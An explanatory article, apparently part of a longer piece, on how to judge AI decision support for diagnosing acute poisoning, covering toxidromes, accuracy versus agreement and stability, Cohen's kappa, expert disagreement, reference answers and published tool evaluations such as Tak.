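# When AI diagnostic support is safe to rely on: simple cases, hard cases and stable predictions

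## Diagnosing poisoning with AI support, and the argument for trusting it

Decision support software offers a diagnosis or a recommendation to a clinician, who makes the decision. In the 1970s, researchers built MYCIN, a program that combined rules with probabilities to advise physicians on antibiotics. Many of today's tools are models that learn from patient records or from text. An appealing argument for using such a model in a hospital is that it gives the same answers as experts on easy cases, and gives the same answer every time on cases where experts disagree. Whether that is enough to rely on the model is a question for any field of medicine.

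Emergency toxicology, the treatment of acute poisoning, is a good field in which to ask when AI diagnostic support is safe to rely on. The physician has minutes to act, the specialist is often off site, and the test that might settle the diagnosis comes back late. Poisoning is also common. The American Heart Association's *Part 10* (2025), a chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, reports more than 105,000 deaths from drug overdose in the United States in 2023.

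### How a physician diagnoses a poisoned patient

The physician first has to decide whether the patient will die without immediate treatment, based on a bedside examination and, if the patient can talk, a few questions. Laboratory tests are little help at this point, as Chary, Boyer and Burns (2021) explain in *Diagnosis of Acute Poisoning Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. An opioid can slow a patient's breathing within minutes, but its breakdown products do not show in urine for hours, and blood samples often have to go to a specialised laboratory that takes days or weeks to report. Treatment therefore often has to start before anyone has identified the poison, as the American Heart Association (2023) notes in its guidance on poisoning, and support for breathing and circulation takes priority.

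Much of the care for poisoning needs no diagnosis. The diagnosis mainly helps clinicians choose an antidote, and some antidotes do harm when given for the wrong poison.

*Management of the critically poisoned patient* (Boyle, Bechtel and Holstege, 2009) singles out the blood level of acetaminophen (paracetamol) as a useful test, which can be enough by itself to decide treatment after a single acute overdose. It finds the routine urine drug screen much less useful. Most screens at that time missed fentanyl, ketamine and the sedative GHB. Some drugs also stay detectable for days after use, so a positive result may have nothing to do with why the patient is unconscious.

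The history is often no better. *Recreational Drug Overdose* (Zellner, Eyer and colleagues, 2024) compared the admission reports of 872 patients at a Munich toxicology unit with laboratory analysis of their urine. The reports drew on the patient's own account, bystanders, the ambulance crew or the first physician's clinical guess. The median patient had taken one class of drug according to the history and three according to the urine analysis. Part of that gap arises because urine also shows drugs taken on earlier days. But the widest differences were for benzodiazepines, pregabalin and cannabis, and the first two are sedating drugs that matter a great deal in a patient who will not wake up. Clinicians gave antidotes before any laboratory results arrived, and eleven patients received naloxone, the opioid antidote, although their urine did not test positive for opioids.

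Other figures are worse. In a Finnish study of 51 poisoned patients, cited in the German review *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine*, what patients said they had taken, and how much, matched the laboratory results in only 27% of cases. *A Narrative Review on Toxidromes in the Psychiatric Population* (Dutta, Buciuc and colleagues, 2025) advises physicians to piece the history together from relatives, ambulance crews, pill counts and pharmacy records, and to record how reliable each source is.

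### Toxidromes and where they overlap

When there is no test result and the history is incomplete, the physician relies on toxidromes, which are patterns of bedside signs that point to a class of poison. Heroin and methadone produce the same toxidrome, so the physician cannot identify the specific drug from it, but knowing the class is often enough for immediate treatment.

Chary and colleagues list six canonical toxidromes. The table below adds signs from Boyle and colleagues, and typical agents and treatments from the review by Dutta and colleagues.

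| Toxidrome | Typical agents | Mental state | Pupils | Skin and secretions | Other signs | Treatment beyond general support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid | Heroin, fentanyl, oxycodone, methadone | Sedated | Small | No typical change | Slow breathing, few bowel sounds | Naloxone |
| Sedative-hypnotic | Benzodiazepines, barbiturates, alcohol | Sedated | Normal or slightly small | Normal | Slurred speech, unsteady gait; slow breathing when severe | Flumazenil, in a few low-risk patients |
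| Cholinergic | Organophosphate and carbamate insecticides | Confused or sedated; seizures | Small | Sweat, tears, saliva, fluid in the airways | Slow heart, vomiting, diarrhoea | Atropine, sometimes pralidoxime |
| Anticholinergic | Diphenhydramine, atropine, tricyclic antidepressants | Delirious, hallucinating | Large | Dry, warm, flushed | Fast heart, high temperature, retained urine | Benzodiazepines; physostigmine in selected patients |
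| Sympathomimetic | Cocaine, amphetamines | Agitated | Large | Sweating | Fast heart, high blood pressure, high temperature | Benzodiazepines, cooling |
| Serotonin toxicity | Antidepressants, especially in combination | Agitated, confused | No defining change | Sweating | Muscle jerks (clonus), brisk reflexes, fast heart, high temperature | Benzodiazepines, cyproheptadine |

Anticholinergic and sympathomimetic poisoning look similar because both cause a racing heart, large pupils, a high temperature and an altered mental state. Sweating helps tell them apart, since sympathomimetics such as cocaine make patients sweat, while anticholinergics such as antihistamines leave their skin dry.

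Poisonings that leave patients drowsy or unconscious are also hard to tell apart. Opioids, sedatives and cholinergic poisons can all do this, and opioids and cholinergic poisons also both cause small pupils and slow breathing. Normal pupils suggest a sedative, while tears, excess saliva, vomiting and fluid in the lungs suggest a cholinergic poison, but the physician has to think to look for them.

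Textbook signs may also be absent. Boyle and colleagues mention that beta blockers may keep a patient's heart from racing, whatever stimulant the patient has taken, and that meperidine, an opioid painkiller, does not shrink the pupils. A second drug or a severe lack of oxygen can hide the pinpoint pupils of an opioid overdose. If the Munich figures are representative, recreational drug users usually take mixtures. Sometimes the cause is not poisoning. A drowsy patient who smells of alcohol may be bleeding inside the skull, and an agitated patient who seems anticholinergic may have an infection.

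Some misdiagnoses do more harm than others. When a physician suspects a combined opioid and benzodiazepine overdose, the American Heart Association recommends giving naloxone first. Flumazenil, which reverses benzodiazepines, can cause seizures and dangerous heart rhythms, and the association judges that its risks probably exceed its benefits in a coma of unknown cause. A physician who mistakes insecticide poisoning for an opioid overdose will give naloxone and may omit atropine, the drug the patient needs.

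*Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the few studies of how well clinicians diagnose poisoning. In one that is nearly forty years old, clinicians identified the right toxidrome in 79% to 88% of cases. In a Norwegian study of 665 poisoned patients from 2008, doctors' assessment of which drug was involved matched the toxicology results in 45%. The figures come from different hospitals and decades, so the size of the gap means little, but they fit the idea that the class of drug is easier to identify than the drug itself.

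### An emergency physician without a toxicologist

Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious man of about forty to an emergency physician working a night shift in a hospital with no toxicologist. The man is breathing six times a minute and has pinpoint pupils and a syringe in his jacket. The physician enters these signs into a decision-support tool, which returns "opioid". Nearly any toxicologist would have given the same answer. This is a simple case, meaning one on which qualified experts, working separately, agree.

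The diagnosis would be less clear if the man's pupils were small but not pinpoint, his shirt damp and his heart slow, and a neighbour mentioned both sleeping tablets and a shed full of old pesticides. One toxicologist might answer opioid, another sedative, and a third cholinergic. This is a hard case, meaning one on which qualified experts, working separately, give different answers. The physician still needs a likely class of poison within minutes.

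Physicians can phone for help from 55 regional poison centres in the United States and five in Canada, all backed by toxicologists. Where such a service exists, an AI tool should therefore be compared with a physician who can call it. Rural or poorer settings may have no such expertise. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2025) lists this shortage among the main reasons to want AI in this field.

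The tools differ in where their knowledge comes from. Some use rules that experts write. Tak, a program by Chary and colleagues, has 34 rules with probabilities attached. For example, agitation counts four times as strongly towards a sympathomimetic poison as towards serotonin toxicity. Rules are easy to inspect and need little data, but experts have to write and maintain them, and for Tak they also had to estimate many of the probabilities.

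Other tools learn from the records of poison centres. *Decision Support for Intoxication Prediction Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes ToxNet, which combines patterns across patients with a comparison against textbook symptoms. Yong and colleagues report that ToxNet's developers trained it on 781,278 recorded calls.

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can read an ambulance report as it stands. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (2026) describes DeToxR, a small language model tuned to choose among 14 classes of toxin. Hospitals can also use general-purpose models. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied the use of such models to draft the first senior ward-round record for patients with acute poisoning, which sets out the diagnosis and the direction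 of treatment.

### Accuracy, agreement and stability

People who praise a diagnostic tool as "reliable" may have any of three measurements in mind.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the tool gives the reference answer, which is the answer evaluators score against. The reference answer may come from a laboratory test, the patient's later course or expert judgement. Agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, correct or not. Stability is how little the tool's answer changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the run or the wording of the input. A simple measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of cases whose answer changes between two runs or two equivalent versions of the input.

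People can agree closely on a rating that is inaccurate. Smith and colleagues describe a small American study in which doctors and nurses used a bedside scale for drunkenness to score 30 emergency patients. The staff agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet their scores barely correlated with the alcohol in the patients' blood (0.09). This is partly because blood alcohol is an imperfect measure of drunkenness, since a habitual drinker can look sober at a high blood level. But the scale was still useless as a measure of blood alcohol, and checking only whether the staff agreed would not have revealed that.

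A tool's accuracy can also stay the same while its diagnoses change. Suppose a tool diagnoses the same ten patients twice. The first time it is wrong about patients 1, 2 and 3, and the second time about patients 4, 5 and 6. Its accuracy is 70% both times, so a physician who saw only that figure would not know that the diagnosis had changed for six of the ten patients, a flip rate of 60%.

When a question has a single right answer, every flip between two runs includes at least one error, so the average error rate over the two runs is at least half the flip rate. In this example, half of the 60% flip rate is 30%, which is exactly the error rate on each run. A low flip rate, however, does not guarantee a low error rate. A program that prints "opioid" for every patient never flips, but it is right only for the patients who took opioids.

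West, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, scored diagnosis and consistency separately. They gave two chatbots five emergencies, including an opioid overdose, three times each. GPT-4o earned full marks for diagnosis but 1.6 out of 2 for consistency, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks for both. Averaging the scores would have hidden the difference between GPT-4o's two results. However, five scenarios with models from 2024 are weak evidence about current tools.

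Agreement needs one more refinement, because two raters will often coincide by luck. If most patients on a ward took opioids, two people who say "opioid" most of the time will agree most of the time without looking at anyone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

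Say a toxicologist and a tool each sort the same 100 patients into "opioid" and "other":

| | Tool: opioid | Tool: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist: opioid | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Toxicologist: other | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 patients, so $p_o = 0.80$, which sounds respectable. By chance both would say "opioid" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and "other" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so $p_e = 0.68$. Then

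$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.12}{0.32} = 0.375$$

Most of the 80% agreement would be expected by chance. If each rater had split the patients evenly between the two answers, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80% would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappas from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless the mix of patients is similar.

Kappa values in real poisoning cases are often about this low. In a Norwegian study of 320 acute poisonings that Smith and colleagues summarise, kappa between the doctors' impression and the laboratory results was 0.38 for opiates, 0.43 for GHB and 0.18 for benzodiazepines. Because the doctors were compared with a laboratory, those kappas give some indication of accuracy. Between a tool and a toxicologist, kappa measures only agreement, so it can rise when the tool makes the same mistakes as the toxicologist.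 Chary and colleagues chose kappa partly because they wanted Tak to resemble human experts in its wrong diagnoses as well as its right ones.

### The argument for relying on the tool

With these terms in hand, the case for trusting the tool looks like this:

1. On simple cases, the tool gives the answer that experts give.
2. On hard cases, the tool gives the same answer every time.
3. Consistency on hard cases shows sound judgement on those cases.
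4. So the physician can rely on the tool, on simple and hard cases alike.

Physicians most want help with hard cases, but those cases have no agreed answer to score the tool against. Consistency is appealing because it seems to avoid this problem: anyone can measure it by asking the tool again, without a laboratory or a panel of toxicologists. It also seems necessary, since a physician could not rely on a colleague who gave a different diagnosis each time they were asked about the same case.

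Supporting premise 1 requires a set of cases that experts have sorted into simple and hard, independently and without seeing the tool's answers. It also requires the tool's results on the simple cases, reported separately for each class, because if three patients in a hundred have cholinergic poisoning, a tool that misses all three can still score 97% overall. Reference answers that do not come from the experts would also help, since experts can agree and still be wrong.

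Testing premise 2 means running the same hard cases repeatedly, with changes that should not affect the answer, and counting how often the answer changes. The evaluators should decide beforehand what counts as the same answer. A change from "opioid" to "opioid, possibly with a sedative" could be a harmless rewording, or it could affect which antidote the physician chooses.

Premise 3 connects the tool's behaviour to the truth, so further repetition cannot support it. Supporting it would require hard cases whose answer was later established by the laboratory or the patient's course, and a count of how often the stable and unstable answers each proved right. Even this takes some care in poisoning, because a drug found in the urine did not necessarily cause the harm.

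Premises 1 to 3 are about the software, but the conclusion is about physicians relying on it, which they do under pressure and with other information available. Testing the conclusion therefore requires evidence on whether physicians make better decisions with the tool than without it, or than with a call to the poison centre. That evidence should cover the patients they actually see, including some who have a brain bleed and have not been poisoned.

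A more modest conclusion, close to one Chary and colleagues suggest, is that the tool should handle routine cases so that experts can spend their time on complicated ones. This conclusion doesn't need premises 2 and 3, but it requires a way to tell whether a case is routine or complicated before anyone knows the diagnosis.

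## Sorting simple from hard cases when experts disagree

Before evaluators can check a tool against experts on simple cases, they have to decide which cases are simple. They can set the difficulty when they build the cases, or grade it by expert votes, one rater's score or the tool's own confidence. The same case can count as simple under one method and hard under another.

### Ways to grade difficulty

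Evaluators can build a case of known difficulty by listing the textbook signs of one toxidrome and replacing some with signs of another, as Chary and colleagues did for the simulated patients they used to test Tak. The more signs they replace, the harder the case should be. Every case has an intended answer, and evaluators can make as many hard cases as they want.

But the number of replaced signs is a crude measure of difficulty, because every sign counts the same. Replacing sweaty skin with dry skin in a case of cocaine poisoning removes the best clue against anticholinergic poisoning, while a small change in blood pressure may make no difference. Boyle and colleagues also point out that other illnesses and medicines alter the signs of real patients, and constructed cases tend to leave these out. When a case fits the second toxidrome nearly as well as the first, a toxicologist who names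 the second has not clearly made a mistake.

Evaluators can instead show each case to several experts separately and count how many give the same answer. This follows from the definition of a simple case, but the result depends on the size of the panel. Suppose 80% of toxicologists would say that a patient had taken an opioid, and the other 20% would say a sedative. Two toxicologists picked at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Three will all agree 52% of the time, and five only 33% of the time. The same patient will therefore usually count as a simple case with a panel of two and as a hard case with a panel of five.

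Experts may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as unclear instructions. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) gives this example in its study of how dermatologists diagnose photographs of skin.

The main problem with votes is that they exist only after several experts have seen the case. They are useful for studying past cases but don't help with a patient who has just arrived. A physician who could get five toxicologists to look at the patient would have little need for the tool. Votes can show that a tool does well on simple cases and badly on hard ones, but the physician still won't know whether a new case is simple or hard.

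It is quicker to have one nurse or physician score a case's complexity on arrival, say from 1 to 5, but people use such scales differently. For example, the dermatologists whose diagnoses Stutz and colleagues analysed gave a confidence value for each diagnosis. These values were not comparable between dermatologists, so researchers used only the order in which each dermatologist ranked the diagnoses. A rater can also miss what makes a case hard. A physician who doesn't think of insecticide poisoning will see small pupils and slow breathing and score the case as an easy opioid overdose.

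The tool's confidence is also available within seconds for every patient, but using it to sort cases means trusting the tool to judge its own accuracy. If the tool is 95% confident that a man with insecticide poisoning took an opioid, the evaluators will classify a dangerous error as a simple case. Confidence also depends on the labels that developers used to adjust it. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz and colleagues (2023) calibrated a skin classifier that returns a list of possible diagnoses. They used single labels taken from expert votes, so that the list should contain the right diagnosis 72% of the time. When they checked the lists against the experts' actual range of answers, coverage fell short by 10% on average.

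A hospital could combine these methods by using expert votes to grade past cases, then checking whether anything known when a patient arrives, such as a history of several drugs, predicts which cases divided the experts. Such a predictor would make mistakes, so the hospital would have to test it like any other diagnostic tool.

### How often toxicologists agree

Chary and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had systematically studied how well toxicologists agree when they diagnose by toxidrome. Without such a study, it is hard to say what share of poisoned patients are simple cases. But experts in toxicology and neighboring fields have independently judged related questions, and their agreement ranges from poor to very good.

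*Medical examiner and medical toxicologist agreement on cause of death* (Vlahov, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) matched death records to poison-centre calls in one large urban area over seven years. It compared the cause of death given by the medical examiner with the judgement of a panel of toxicologists. The two agreed in 66% of 321 deaths, with a kappa of only 0.25. Some of the disagreement may have come from unequal information, since Vlahov and colleagues recommend that the two specialties share what they know.

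*Missed opportunities* (2016) examined whether better care could have prevented deaths from poisoning. Two toxicologists screened 390 published case summaries. Their agreement was 0.58 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. They set aside the deaths that both considered definitely not preventable, which left 78. When five physicians from several specialties scored those on a six-point scale, weighted kappa was 0.24. The panel had different members, but it also had harder cases to judge, because the screening had removed the clear ones.

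Experts on liver damage from medicines have similar trouble agreeing. In 250 cases described in *Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Causality Assessment*, three reviewers separately judged how likely a particular drug was to have caused the damage. All three agreed in 27% of cases, and weighted kappa was 0.23. Most disagreements were small, though. In another 43% of cases, two reviewers agreed and the third was one category away.

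Agreement was much higher in *Development of an algorithm to identify serious opioid toxicity in children*. Two clinicians reviewed 156 cases and agreed on 91.7% (kappa 0.83). They knew which class of drug they were looking for and had the medical records. In eight of the 13 cases that went to a committee, one clinician had called opioid toxicity possible and the other had excluded it.

Experts seem to agree well when they are looking for one known poison, but poorly when they have to judge how much each possible cause contributed to an outcome. Their agreement on the class of poison, based on the first bedside signs, is probably somewhere in between. A hospital that wants to know how many of its cases are simple will have to measure this in its own patients.

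### Where the reference answer comes from

Grading a case's difficulty is a separate task from choosing its reference answer. Five toxicologists can all agree on the wrong diagnosis, or disagree about a patient whose diagnosis a blood test later confirms.

Laboratory confirmation is the most attractive source of reference answers because it does not depend on the experts' opinion. But a drug that shows up on a screen may not have caused the symptoms. Smith and colleagues report that urine and saliva tests can stay positive for several weeks after heavy use of some substances. If a man used heroin on Saturday and breathed in insecticide on Monday, evaluators who take their reference answers from the urine screen will label him "opioid" and mark a tool wrong for answering "cholinergic".

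Smith and colleagues also point out that clinicians order tests when they suspect something. A collection of laboratory-confirmed cases will therefore include too few patients whose poisoning nobody suspected, though a tool might be most useful for them. Patients' own accounts are too unreliable to fill the gap, as *Accuracy of Patient‐Reported Exposure to New Psychoactive Substances and Other Illicit Drugs* confirmed in Australian emergency departments.

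Follow-up can help establish the cause. If a patient wakes up promptly after naloxone, an opioid was probably responsible, and a brain scan can show a bleed. But many patients recover with breathing support whatever they took, so doctors learn little about the poison from their recovery. In a third of the cases in the study by Vlahov and colleagues, the cause remained uncertain even after the patient died. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research on second opinions in which researchers could not always establish which of two doctors had been more accurate.

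When neither laboratory tests nor the course of the patient's illness gives an answer, evaluators often ask a panel to agree on one. *Evaluation of the quality and value of data sources for postmarket surveillance* describes how five experts did this for children who had taken cough and cold medicines. Each expert first judged alone, using written definitions, whether the medicine had caused the harm. The panel then discussed any differences until everyone agreed, or took a majority vote if they could not. Every quarter, the panel also rejudged a random 10% of the previous quarter's cases without knowing which cases were repeats, so the organisers could measure its consistency.

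Discussion among experts can correct a misread chart or a misunderstood definition. It also hides their disagreement, because the final record contains one answer whether the panel was unanimous from the start or argued for an hour. Bokov and colleagues argue that consensus cannot stand in for quality, since a group can persuade itself of a wrong answer. Having an adjudicator break ties does not solve this either. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, recommend treating the adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have decided differently. The simplest remedy is to keep the experts' first, separate answers alongside the agreed one.

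Stutz and colleagues go further by not relying on a single agreed answer. For each of their photographs, several dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses, drawn from 419 conditions. The usual method weights each diagnosis by its rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), adds up the weights and treats the diagnosis with the highest total as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities that could plausibly have produced the dermatologists' rankings. They then scored each classifier against every set and averaged the results.

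In one example, six dermatologists disagreed about a photograph, mainly over whether it showed a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier listed three possible diagnoses, including hemangioma but not melanoma. Its list contained the leading diagnosis in 70% of the generated sets under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second classifier listed both conditions and scored 100% and 99%. If evaluators had labelled the photograph "hemangioma", both classifiers would have scored perfectly, although the first had missed a possible cancer.

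The leading diagnosis was seriously uncertain for at least a quarter of the photographs in the collection. Measured accuracy differed by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets of probabilities. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the answers more certain on average, but many cases remained uncertain.

This method has two weaknesses. The results depend on the reliability assigned to each dermatologist in the statistical model, and there is no obviously correct setting, so Stutz and colleagues tried a range of them. The probabilities also describe expert opinion, so if 60% of toxicologists say "opioid", the patient does not necessarily have a 60% chance of having taken one.

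For poisoning, the best reference answer probably combines laboratory results, interpreted alongside the timing of the symptoms and the response to treatment, with the separate votes of several toxicologists. When these conflict, evaluators should record the case as unresolved and keep it in the results.

### What happens when evaluators drop disputed cases

Suppose five toxicologists separately diagnose 100 patients, and evaluators use the majority answer as the reference. Under a rule from Elangovan and colleagues, a sixth toxicologist can be expected to match the majority about as often as the first five did. If the panel split 3 to 2 on a case, the sixth would have about a 60% chance of matching the majority.

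| Vote of the five toxicologists | Cases | Tool matches the majority | Sixth toxicologist expected to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 60 | 57 (95%) | 60 (100%) |
| 4 to 1 | 25 | 19 (76%) | 20 (80%) |
| 3 to 2 | 15 | 9 (60%) | 9 (60%) |
| All cases | 100 | 85 (85%) | 89 (89%) |

If the evaluators drop the 40 disputed cases, the tool's accuracy rises from 85% to 95%. The 95% is a fair figure for simple cases, but it is misleading if a hospital takes it as the accuracy for all its patients, because the tool matched the majority on only 70% of those 40 hard cases.

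Keeping the disputed cases but giving each a majority label causes another problem. A patient whom three toxicologists diagnosed as "opioid" and two as "cholinergic" gets the same label as a patient whom all five diagnosed as "opioid". A tool that outputs "cholinergic" for the first patient scores zero, although two of the five experts made the same diagnosis. If those two were right, a tool that outputs "opioid" gets full credit for a mistake that could keep the patient from getting a needed antidote.

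Majority labels also make it hard to tell good tools from bad ones when experts are divided. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that if experts split 3 to 2 on each of 100 cases, another expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more. That expert would average about 60%, while choosing between the two diagnoses by coin toss would average 50%. On cases where nine experts in ten agree, the expert would average about 90% and the coin toss still 50%.

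Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had voted on each finding, and the researchers compared the majority answer with the answers of three other radiologists and several AI models. On whether the heart was enlarged, GPT-5.1 matched the majority for 56% of the X-rays that had split the panel 3 to 2, 71% of those with a 4 to 1 vote, and 90% of the unanimous ones. It matched the majority for 73% of X-rays overall, so dropping every disputed X-ray would have raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points.

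Only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 96%, more than the 90% the actual program scored. The three radiologists averaged 98%.

The results for tubes, pacemakers and other devices visible on the X-rays are more surprising, because GPT-5.1 came closer to the radiologists when the panel was divided than when it was unanimous. On the X-rays with a 3 to 2 vote, GPT-5.1 scored 60% and the radiologists 67%, while on the unanimous ones it scored 72% and they scored 98%. Newer models may well do better, but a tool that scores about as well as experts on hard cases may do so only because the experts' own scores are low there.

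Evaluators sometimes drop cases for reasons other than expert disagreement. Chary and colleagues left out 18 of their 300 simulated patients. The two toxicologists could not reach consensus on these patients, but both considered them medically implausible. They made up 6% of the cases, so leaving them out could not have changed Tak's overall accuracy by more than six percentage points.

Chary, Reid and Litovitz (2026) removed far more cases in *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*, which tested two online tools that advise the public on whether to stay at home, phone a poison centre or go to hospital. Of 1,274 calls to a poison centre, they excluded 474, including 135 involving self-harm, 96 involving several substances and 16 involving an unknown substance. These exclusions made sense for tools meant for low-risk exposures, and the centre had told 93% of the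 remaining callers to stay at home. But an emergency physician can learn very little from the results, because the excluded calls are much closer to the cases that physician sees.

The same test shows that measuring agreement can make a cautious tool look bad. One of the two tools, webPOISONCONTROL, had a kappa of only 0.22 with the centre. It referred 36% of the cases to a poison centre, and each referral counted as a disagreement because the centre's staff could not refer callers to themselves.

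Exclusions can also make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all considered good enough to grade. It kept only the 78 for which the researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's diagnoses. On average, these 78 had more possible diagnoses than the 240 left out, and dermatologists were less confident about them. The cases were dropped for a technical reason, but this changed the test's difficulty in a direction readers could not have predicted.

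Evaluators should therefore report how many cases they dropped and why, and give separate results for each level of expert agreement. Elangovan and colleagues also ask for the number of experts, the number of cases and the share of positive cases at each level. The share of positive cases would have shown how weak the 90% score for enlarged hearts was.

### Measuring a model against experts who disagree

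Another approach is to compare a model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, developed two scores for this and tried them on 360 written conversations between a patient and a doctor. In half of the conversations, one expert played a patient with a known disease and another asked questions to identify it. In the other half, an actor played the patient and a language model played the doctor. Seven resident physicians, still in specialist training, and eight language models each read all 360 conversations and gave three possible diagnoses for each.

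Because everyone answered in free text, the researchers needed a way to decide whether two diagnoses were the same. They trained a program on 4,833 pairs of diagnoses that three medical experts had labelled by vote. On 1,469 new pairs, it was right 98% of the time. But always answering "different" would have scored about 90%, since the program's other results imply that only about one pair in ten was a true match. Some of its answers are also debatable, such as a published example that matches pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

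The scores start from two measures of agreement between a model $A$ and an expert $E$, who each list $k$ diagnoses for $n$ cases:

$$P_{AE} = \frac{1}{nk^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i \qquad\qquad R_{AE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\chi_i$$

In case $i$, there are $k^2$ ways to pair one of the model's diagnoses with one of the expert's, and $\mu_i$ is the number of these pairs that match. The value of $\chi_i$ is 1 if at least one pair matches and 0 otherwise. Kopanichuk and colleagues call $P$ precision and $R$ recall. They calculate the same quantities for every pair of experts, $P_{EE'}$ and $R_{EE'}$, and then divide:

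$$\text{RPAD} = \frac{(1-H)\max P_{AE} + H\,\overline{P_{AE}}}{(1-H)\min P_{EE'} + H\,\overline{P_{EE'}}}$$

RPAD stands for relative precision of algorithmic diagnostics. Relative recall, RRAD, has the same formula with $R$ in place of $P$. The bar means an average, and $H$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strict the comparison is. With $H = 1$, a score above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other, on average. With $H = 0$, the formula compares the model's agreement with its closest expert to the agreement between the two experts who differ most. This is a very lenient test, because it compares the best of seven model-expert results with the worst of 21 results between pairs of experts.

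On the strict version, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest relative precision for a single diagnosis, at 1.15, followed by GPT-4o at 1.13 and GigaChat-Max at 1.09. Kopanichuk and colleagues do not consider the differences between these three meaningful. Three other models scored 0.88. Six of the eight models scored above 1 for relative recall with three diagnoses. The other two, Llama-405B and a smaller Qwen model, failed even the lenient version.

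A divided panel can by itself produce a score above 1, so such a score doesn't show that the tool outperformed the doctors. If three toxicologists say "opioid" and two say "cholinergic" for the same patient, four of the ten possible pairs agree, or 40%. A tool that answers "opioid" agrees with three of the five toxicologists, or 60%, so its relative precision is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A tool that answers "cholinergic" scores 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. When all five toxicologists agree, no tool can score more than 1. A tool can therefore get its best score on the patient the experts are least sure about, whether or not its diagnosis is correct.

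In half of the conversations, the actors played patients with a known disease, so the researchers could have checked those diagnoses against the script. But their scores use only the residents' answers, so the scores measure agreement.

They also argue that their scores separate models better than Cohen's kappa does. The kappas between DeepSeek-V3 and the residents overlapped completely with the kappas among the residents, which they take as a sign that kappa isn't sensitive enough. Standard kappa does have drawbacks here, because it considers only the first diagnosis and treats two closely related diagnoses as a complete disagreement. But the overlap might also mean that the model's first diagnoses matched a resident's about as well as another resident's did. For any given setting, the new formula divides every model's score by the same number, which makes the scores easier to read but can't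 change the order of the models or make two of them easier to tell apart.

Kopanichuk and colleagues calculated how much each model's agreement varied from one resident to the next, and how much each resident's agreement with the other six varied. The most relevant finding for reliability is that the residents' agreement varied more than any model's, in some cases several times as much. A model's measured accuracy could therefore depend heavily on which doctor supplied the reference answers, which is a good reason to use several.

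The figure measures how evenly a model agrees with different people, and a model that usually gives the most common answer will do well on it. It therefore doesn't prove that the models were more stable than the doctors. To find out whether a model repeats its own diagnoses, evaluators would have to give it the same conversation more than once.

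## How poisoning models have done on simple and hard cases

Researchers have tested models on simulated poisonings, calls to poison centres, hospital patients with laboratory results, and written case descriptions. The models got most simple cases right and usually did much worse on hard ones. Doctors given the same information often did badly on the hard cases too, so a low score may mean that the model lacks skill or that the case contains too little information.

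### Simulated patients with misleading signs

Tak is a useful place to start because Chary and colleagues tested it at three set levels of difficulty, although it dates from 2021 and newer methods have overtaken it.

Tak combines whichever of its 34 probabilistic rules match the patient's signs and reports the most probable toxidrome. Agitation, for example, points more strongly to a sympathomimetic poison such as cocaine than to serotonin toxicity, but other signs can outweigh it. A physician can look up which rules produced the answer.

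Chary and colleagues invented 300 patients, each with five findings, according to Health Exec's *AI with ‘transparent clinical reasoning’ might stand in for busy toxicologists*, a news report on the study. Some patients had only signs of the intended toxidrome, while others had one or two misleading signs. Two toxicologists also diagnosed the patients and settled on a consensus. The table shows agreement with the intended answer, measured by kappa, and a rough estimate of the share of correct diagnoses. The estimate assumes that the six toxidromes were equally common, so a rater would be right one time in six by chance.

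| Misleading signs | Tak | Expert consensus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 (about 88% correct) | 0.99 (about 99%) |
| One | 0.56 (about 63%) | 0.78 (about 82%) |
| Two | 0.29 (about 41%) | 0.27 (about 39%) |

Chary and colleagues report kappas that put the experts well ahead of Tak on the two easier levels. On the hardest level Tak led by 0.02, which is too little to mean anything in a test of this size. Yet they conclude nearly the opposite, that Tak performs comparably to humans on the two easier levels and that humans outperform it on the hardest. They also write that Tak reached about half of human performance on the hardest cases, which cannot be right if the kappas are.

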